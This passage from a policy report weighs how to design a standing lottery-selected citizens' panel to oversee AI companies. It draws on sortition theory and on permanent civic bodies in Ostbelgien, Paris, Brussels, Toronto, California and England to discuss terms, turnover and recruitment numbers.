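The example meets all three. If the population is 8,000, the eight seats give everyone a one-in-1,000 chance. The largest group has four seats for 4,000 people, and each small group has one seat for 1,000. If a coin toss decides which small group goes first, everyone also has an equal chance of sitting on each panel.

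Real populations don't divide so neatly, because people differ in age, income, schooling and much else. Kalaycı and Micha therefore measure how different any two people are, and count any set of similar people as a group. Their guarantees limit how different a group's representative may be from the group. A factor of 6 means that if no two members of a group are more than one unit apart, the representative is within six units of some member. In all three results below, everyone has an equal overall chance of serving.

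| What has to be representative | Factor they could guarantee | Seats promised to a large group | Panel sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each panel, and all the panels together | 26 for each panel, 6 for the total | In proportion to its size | Equal |
| Each panel, and the running total after every panel | Grows fourfold with each panel in the sequence | At least one | Equal |
| The running total only | 19 | At least one | Any |

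These factors are large. Suppose age is the only characteristic, and a group's members were all born within a year of each other. A factor of 26 would let someone 26 years older represent them. The proof for the second row allows a gap of about 32 years for a sequence of two panels and 128 years for a sequence of three, which is more than the age difference between any two living people.

The guarantees are stronger for people who are identical on every recorded characteristic. The distance between them is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so their representative must match them on all of those characteristics. The factors are worst cases, and real draws may do far better, but Kalaycı and Micha did not test their methods on real pools.

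Kalaycı and Micha also found a problem with drawing one panel from another. In a population of nine people with 0, 0, 1, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 11 years of schooling, a fair panel of four could have members with 0, 1, 10 and 11 years. A fair sample of three from that panel could then have members with 0, 1 and 10 years. But the people with 11 years of schooling, a third of the population, would have no seat, while the three people with the least schooling would hold two of the three seats. Kalaycı and Micha prove that drawing in two steps preserves representation, up to a fixed factor, if the size of the first panel is a multiple of the size of the second. Otherwise, there may be no guarantee.

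The theory assumes that organisers draw from the whole population and that nobody refuses. Organisers must also know in advance how many panels there will be and how large each one will be, which nobody setting up a permanent body can know. Kalaycı and Micha leave open whether organisers could do without this knowledge.

Another open question, which matters more for a panel with overlapping terms, is whether any run of consecutive panels can be guaranteed to be representative, and nobody has yet proved this in general. If half the members change each year, the sitting members are the two latest intakes. A running total also counts people who left years ago, so it can be representative when the current members are not.

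Organisers can still solve simple cases by hand. Suppose a panel of 60 takes in 30 people a year, and a group makes up 5% of the population, so its share of each intake is one and a half seats. If organisers round down every year, the group has two members on the panel, but if they alternate between one seat and two, it always has three.

### Ostbelgien's council of former members

The best-documented standing body is in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking Community of Belgium, which has its own parliament and about 80,000 inhabitants. In February 2019 the parliament created the 24-person council whose rotation Chwalisz described that year. The council chooses subjects for separate citizens' assemblies of 25 to 50 people, sets their size and timetable, and checks what politicians do with their recommendations. A lottery picks the council's members from among former assembly members.

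*Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (El Herfi, Kies and Paulis, 2025), a study for Luxembourg's parliament, includes the text of the decree. Members serve for 18 months, and a third of the seats change every six months. Organisers can draw replacements in advance for members who leave early.

Turnover seems to be slower in practice. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, who have observed the process since its conception, write in *The Ostbelgien Model* (2025) that a third of the council changes after each assembly. There were six assemblies in the first five years, about one every ten months, and at that pace a full term would last about two and a half years. They add that healthy turnover took some time to achieve and that Covid made attendance more difficult.

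The rule about former members may explain part of this. The decree's timetable requires 16 new council members a year, but one assembly a year produces only 25 to 50 eligible people, so between a third and two thirds of each assembly would have to volunteer again. The rule ensures that everyone on the council already knows how a deliberation works, but it adds a second round of self-selection to the one that produced the assemblies. An AI panel that recruited its members from earlier citizens' assemblies would have the same advantage and drawback.

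The council is cheap to run. El Herfi and colleagues put its fixed cost at about €90,000 a year, plus €50,000 to €150,000 for each assembly. It meets once a month, according to a short guide also called *The Ostbelgien Model*. Members get around €100 a meeting, so if all 24 attended every meeting, their allowances would be about a third of the fixed cost.

The *Eupen Model* (newDemocracy, 2019) sets out the parliament's design, in which one full-time employee would run the lotteries and prepare the information for each assembly. One employee was too few for the original plan of one to three assemblies a year. Staff and council members could not follow up several sets of recommendations at once, so the parliament cut the plan to five assemblies per five-year legislative term. Following up old decisions was a large part of the work, as it would be for a panel that checks whether companies have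 kept their promises.

Council members can't force anyone to act, but the parliament and the government must give reasons for their response to each recommendation. There are three public sessions: one to present the recommendations, one for the politicians' answer and one a year later to review progress. The permanent secretariat reports regularly on how far the government has carried out each proposal, according to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*. The decree entitled council members only to written updates, but they now arrange informal meetings with ministers and sit in on committee meetings.

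Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) lists results including easier access to low-income housing, seats for residents' relatives on the boards of assisted-living facilities, and new funding to attract young people into nursing. Early recommendations had less effect, because many were vague or asked for things that already existed. The clearest result is a ban on smartphones in schools. One assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022, a later group argued for a total one, and the total ban took effect in 2025. Politicians might have done this anyway, since other governments have banned phones in schools without an assembly. But an assembly that disbanded in 2022 could not have kept raising the issue until 2025.

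Politicians have since gained more influence over the agenda. Members of the public no longer need 100 signatures to propose a subject, but at least one subject must now come from the parliament's governing bureau. Velghe and colleagues think this could involve citizens before decisions are made, but they want someone to monitor how much control the parliament takes. If an AI company could fill part of a panel's agenda in the same way, it could keep members busy with harmless questions.

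### Paris and Brussels replace everyone at once

The Paris assembly has 100 members, and its cohorts do not overlap. Officials invited 10,000 people from the electoral rolls for the first cohort, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Paris*. Later cohorts have served for a shorter time, probably because the city returned to its original plan and not because members were leaving. FIDE's *Policy Note 02* describes a one-year mandate that the city could extend by six months.

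Replacing all members at once leaves gaps. Paris had no sitting members for about four months between its first two cohorts. A city can wait that long for advice on street design, but an AI company could release two or three models in that time.

Paris's department for democracy and citizenship runs the city's citizens' assembly (Open Government Partnership, *Paris citizens’ assemby*). Members can put questions to the city council, submit formal proposals and draft a municipal bill. They can also evaluate past policies (Bertelsmann Stiftung, *The Ostbelgien Model*), which is the power closest to oversight.

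The Paris Citizens' Assembly's best-known work is a bill on homelessness, which the city council adopted in July 2024. DemNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law* counts 20 measures, more than 30 witnesses, 16 half-day workshops, seven site visits and three sessions in which members and officials finished the text together. Members earned €50 per half day, or €800 for attending every workshop. DemNext's *From recommendations to implementation* (2025) calls it the first time a major political body had passed legislation written by a citizens' assembly. That is slightly generous, because the city also lists a draft resolution from the first cohort as adopted by the council, and because politicians and civil servants helped write the bill. The result is still more direct than anything the French climate convention achieved. The officials who would have to carry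 out the measures had already agreed to the wording. That is a good way to get a city to act, but a panel judging a company should not need the company's agreement to its wording.

According to FIDE's note, the 100 members can also delegate time-consuming tasks to other groups of citizens. An AI panel could likewise convene a temporary jury for a long investigation while its own members kept up with the routine reports.

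Brussels' permanent climate assembly works more like a series of separate assemblies. Its members change every year and each cycle has a new theme, according to Missions Publiques' *Brussels inaugurates its first Citizens' Climate Assembly*. The first cycle had 100 members and dealt with housing. Members typically meet for one weekend a month over three to six months, and staff at the region's environment agency act as the secretariat. The region has not published the cost.

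A committee of ten members chosen by lot provides continuity by following the government's work for a year and meeting ministers twice. Ministers must respond within three months and again within twelve. Missions Publiques' *Citizens' Climate Assembly of Brussels, 1st Cycle Report* describes the event where ministers reported on the housing proposals, about a year after members had presented them. About 30 citizens attended. El Herfi and colleagues found that the government had responded publicly to the early cycles but carried out few concrete measures.

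They also doubted that the assembly would survive, since a Green minister had led the project and the 2024 elections had changed the region's politics. It has survived so far, with fewer people. Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, reports that about 65 residents began a fourth cycle on October 10, 2026. Its theme is responsible digital technology, and members will send their recommendations to the government in February 2027. They will consider the environmental cost of equipment and data centres, the region's dependence on technology companies, and the use of data and AI. They will also consider access to digital services, which 40% of residents aged 16 to 74 struggle with.

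This is the first of these standing bodies to take up AI, though AI is one of several themes and the body has no brief to examine any company's models. A group of experts from research, government, business and civil society advises the members, suggests speakers and site visits, and comments on early proposals. It includes two staff from FARI, an AI institute run by two Brussels universities. Hannaert writes that FARI does not want to steer the conclusions, but the advisory role gives its staff plenty of opportunity to do so.

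### Toronto, California and England

Three other bodies are closer to oversight, because their members reviewed the work of officials or set principles for experts to apply. Only one recruited its members by a true lottery.

Toronto's planning division created the Planning Review Panel in 2015 to comment on plans and policies while staff were still drafting them. The consultancy MASS LBP ran the lottery. The city sent about 12,000 invitations, and roughly 500 people (about 4%) volunteered for an unpaid two-year term. The first panel had 28 members and the second had 32. Each met for about 11 full days over its two years, and then the whole membership changed.

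Toronto's figures are the best evidence that a two-year commitment need not deter people, but 11 days is a light workload. Members had no power to delay a plan and little need for confidential documents. Their influence is hard to trace because planners could use a comment in a draft without recording its source. The city does not seem to have convened a third panel after the pandemic. No statute required it to, and a panel that depends on one department's goodwill can lapse without a vote to abolish it.

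Every county in California must have a civil grand jury each year, and most have 19 members. The juries investigate cities, school districts and other local public agencies. They have much stronger powers than the other bodies, since they can examine public records, question officials behind closed doors and seek subpoenas. On a 19-member jury, at least 12 members must approve a report. Elected officials then have 60 days to respond, and governing bodies have 90. They must say whether they agree with each finding and what they will do about each recommendation, but they can refuse to act.

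The jurors swear an oath of secrecy, and breaking it can be a crime. These juries are the strongest precedent for giving lay people access to confidential material for a whole year. The precedent is imperfect because few people would pay much for a county's personnel files, while a competitor or a foreign government might pay a great deal for details of an unreleased model. The juries also have no general power to investigate private companies, so a state would need a new law to let them investigate an AI developer.

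People apply or accept a nomination, judges screen them, and the court then draws the jurors by lot from those who remain. Service can amount to a part-time job, but state law sets a minimum fee of only $15 a day. At that rate, 19 jurors meeting 150 days a year would receive $42,750 in total. This oversight is very cheap, but retired people can afford to serve much more easily than parents with jobs.

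To preserve knowledge between juries, judges can keep up to ten consenting jurors for a second year, and a jury can pass on most of its records and evidence to the next one. County lawyers and judges advise the jurors, who can also hire experts if the court approves. An AI panel could transfer evidence the same way, giving new members its reports and the unpublished material behind them even if nobody who had worked on them was still there.

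**The NICE Citizens Council.** England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost. In 2002 it set up a council of 30 members of the public to consider the value judgements behind that advice, such as whether a patient's age should matter. Recruiters chose the members from several thousand applicants to resemble the population, without using a lottery. They excluded people who worked for the health service or its suppliers.

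Members served for up to three years, with a third replaced each year. They met about twice a year for two or three days at a time. A small team at NICE organised the meetings, and hired facilitators ran them. The council heard witnesses in public, so it did not need access to the confidential data that manufacturers gave NICE's expert committees.

The Citizens Council's reports fed into NICE's published guidelines on social value judgements, but NICE did not always follow the council's advice. In 2006 most members supported some form of a "rule of rescue", which would let the health service spend more than usual to save an identifiable person in immediate danger. NICE declined to adopt one because the money would come from other patients whom nobody could name. The council stopped meeting around the middle of the 2010s, and NICE later started a programme that recruits people for one subject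 at a time. The council is still a good model for setting acceptable risk, since members argued about principles and left individual decisions to experts, but it also shows how easily the institution that receives such advice can overrule it.

### Long terms and short terms

The table compares the six bodies' rules. The last column is the average time members have served on the day after a renewal, assuming nobody has left early.

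| Body | Members | Term | Renewal | Lottery | Average time served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostbelgien council | 24 | 18 months | A third every six months, by decree | Yes, among former assembly members | 6 months |
| Paris assembly | 100 | About a year | All at once | Yes | None |
| Brussels climate assembly | 65 to 100 | One cycle | All at once | Yes | None |
| Toronto panel | 28, then 32 | Two years | All at once | Yes | None |
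| California grand juries | Usually 19 | One year | All, or all but ten | Only among screened candidates | None to 6 months |
| NICE council | 30 | Up to three years | A third every year | No | 12 months |

Overlapping terms keep some experienced members on a panel at all times, but they do not raise members' average experience over time. If a panel with two-year terms replaces everyone at once, average experience rises from zero to 24 months and then falls back to zero. If it replaces half its members each year, the average rises from 6 months to 18 and then falls back to 6. Both patterns average 12 months over time. Overlapping terms also prevent a company from scheduling an awkward release for the month after every experienced member has left.

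Overlapping intakes also limit the damage from a bad draw. If campaigners manipulated one year's recruitment, or chance produced a lopsided group, only half of a panel with two intakes would be affected. On a panel replaced a third at a time, as in Ostbelgien, it would be eight of 24 seats.

Longer terms build knowledge but give companies more time to court members, while short terms leave more power with the permanent staff. The plan for Ostbelgien called for a single employee, who would also have run the lottery. An AI panel with short terms should have somebody other than its permanent staff run the draw.

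El Herfi and colleagues warn that a long process can cause fatigue, lost motivation and dropout, though it also gives members a better grasp of the subject. The workload probably matters more than the length of the term. A NICE council member spent perhaps 15 days in meetings over three years, and a Toronto member spent 11. An AI panel that met for 12 weekends a year would require 48 days over two years, more than four times Toronto's load. California's jurors have a heavier workload than that, but they serve for only a year, and courts choose them from people who applied.

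Dividing the work would reduce the load on each member. Sixty members could form three groups of 20, with each group covering four of the 12 weekends a year. With two additional weekends a year for the whole panel, each member would serve 24 days over two years. Each group would specialise a little, and the whole panel would still vote on the results. Two-year terms with half the seats renewed each year then seem a reasonable compromise. Members would spend their first year learning from the older intake and their second teaching the newer one, and organisers would need only one main draw a year. Velghe and colleagues report that for people unused to politics, one experience of participation is often not enough to make them take charge, which is another reason to let them stay past the first year.

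### Staffing a panel of 60

If a panel has 60 seats with two-year terms and replaces half its members each year, organisers recruit 30 new members a year. In the first year they fill all 60 seats, then hold a second lottery to choose the 30 people who will serve only one year, so that terms overlap.

They also have to replace people who leave. A panel of 60 would lose about 17 people a year if they left at the same rate as active members of the Irish assembly, but fewer than one at British Columbia's rate. A cautious organiser would draw 17 alternates along with the new members, for a total of 47 people in a normal year and 77 in the first. These totals are minimums, because some alternates will no longer be available when a seat opens.

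Ten volunteers per place should be enough for ordinary quotas, so a normal year needs a pool of 470. Even if people with only compulsory schooling volunteered as rarely as in Austria, the pool would include about 42 of them, and organisers would need only 11.

A quota on opinions could require a much larger pool. Suppose 6% of the population holds a view that is 25 times less common among volunteers, as indifference to climate change was in Britain. People with that view would be due three of the 47 places but would make up only 0.24% of the pool. To have a 95% chance of at least three such volunteers, organisers would need a pool of about 2,600.

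| Acceptance rate | Letters, first year (pool of 770) | Letters, normal year (pool of 470) | Letters, normal year with a rare opinion (pool of 2,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, as for Belgium's AI panel | 11,000 | 6,700 | 37,000 |
| 4%, as in Toronto | 19,300 | 11,800 | 65,000 |
| 3%, as for the Belgian climate panel | 25,700 | 15,700 | 87,000 |
| 0.5%, a pessimistic guess | 154,000 | 94,000 | 520,000 |

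At Toronto's rate, filling 500 places over ten years of ordinary recruitment would take about 125,000 letters, which would cost $250,000 if each cost $2 to print and post. Members' fees at the Good Council's rate would cost about €864,000 for a single year of 12 weekends, so organisers have little reason to save on letters.

The annual intake also limits what quotas can do. Each of the 30 new seats stands for 3.3% of the population, and many groups are smaller than that. Wyoming has about 0.17% of the American population, so its fair share is one regular seat every 19 years or so. Organisers could set quotas for a few large regions and let the small states within each region take turns, as the two small groups do in Kalaycı and Micha's example. A published schedule could show residents of Wyoming that their turn would come.

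However, a published schedule makes the draw more predictable. If everyone knew that next year's seat for a region had to go to Wyoming, a company could concentrate on a state with fewer than 600,000 people. Organisers could avoid this by fixing how often each state gets a seat and drawing each year's state by lot from those that have not yet had their turn. Reusing a pool of 2,600 people for several intakes could save tens of thousands of letters, but anyone who obtained the list would have years to approach the people on it, and many would have moved house or lost interest by the time their names came up.
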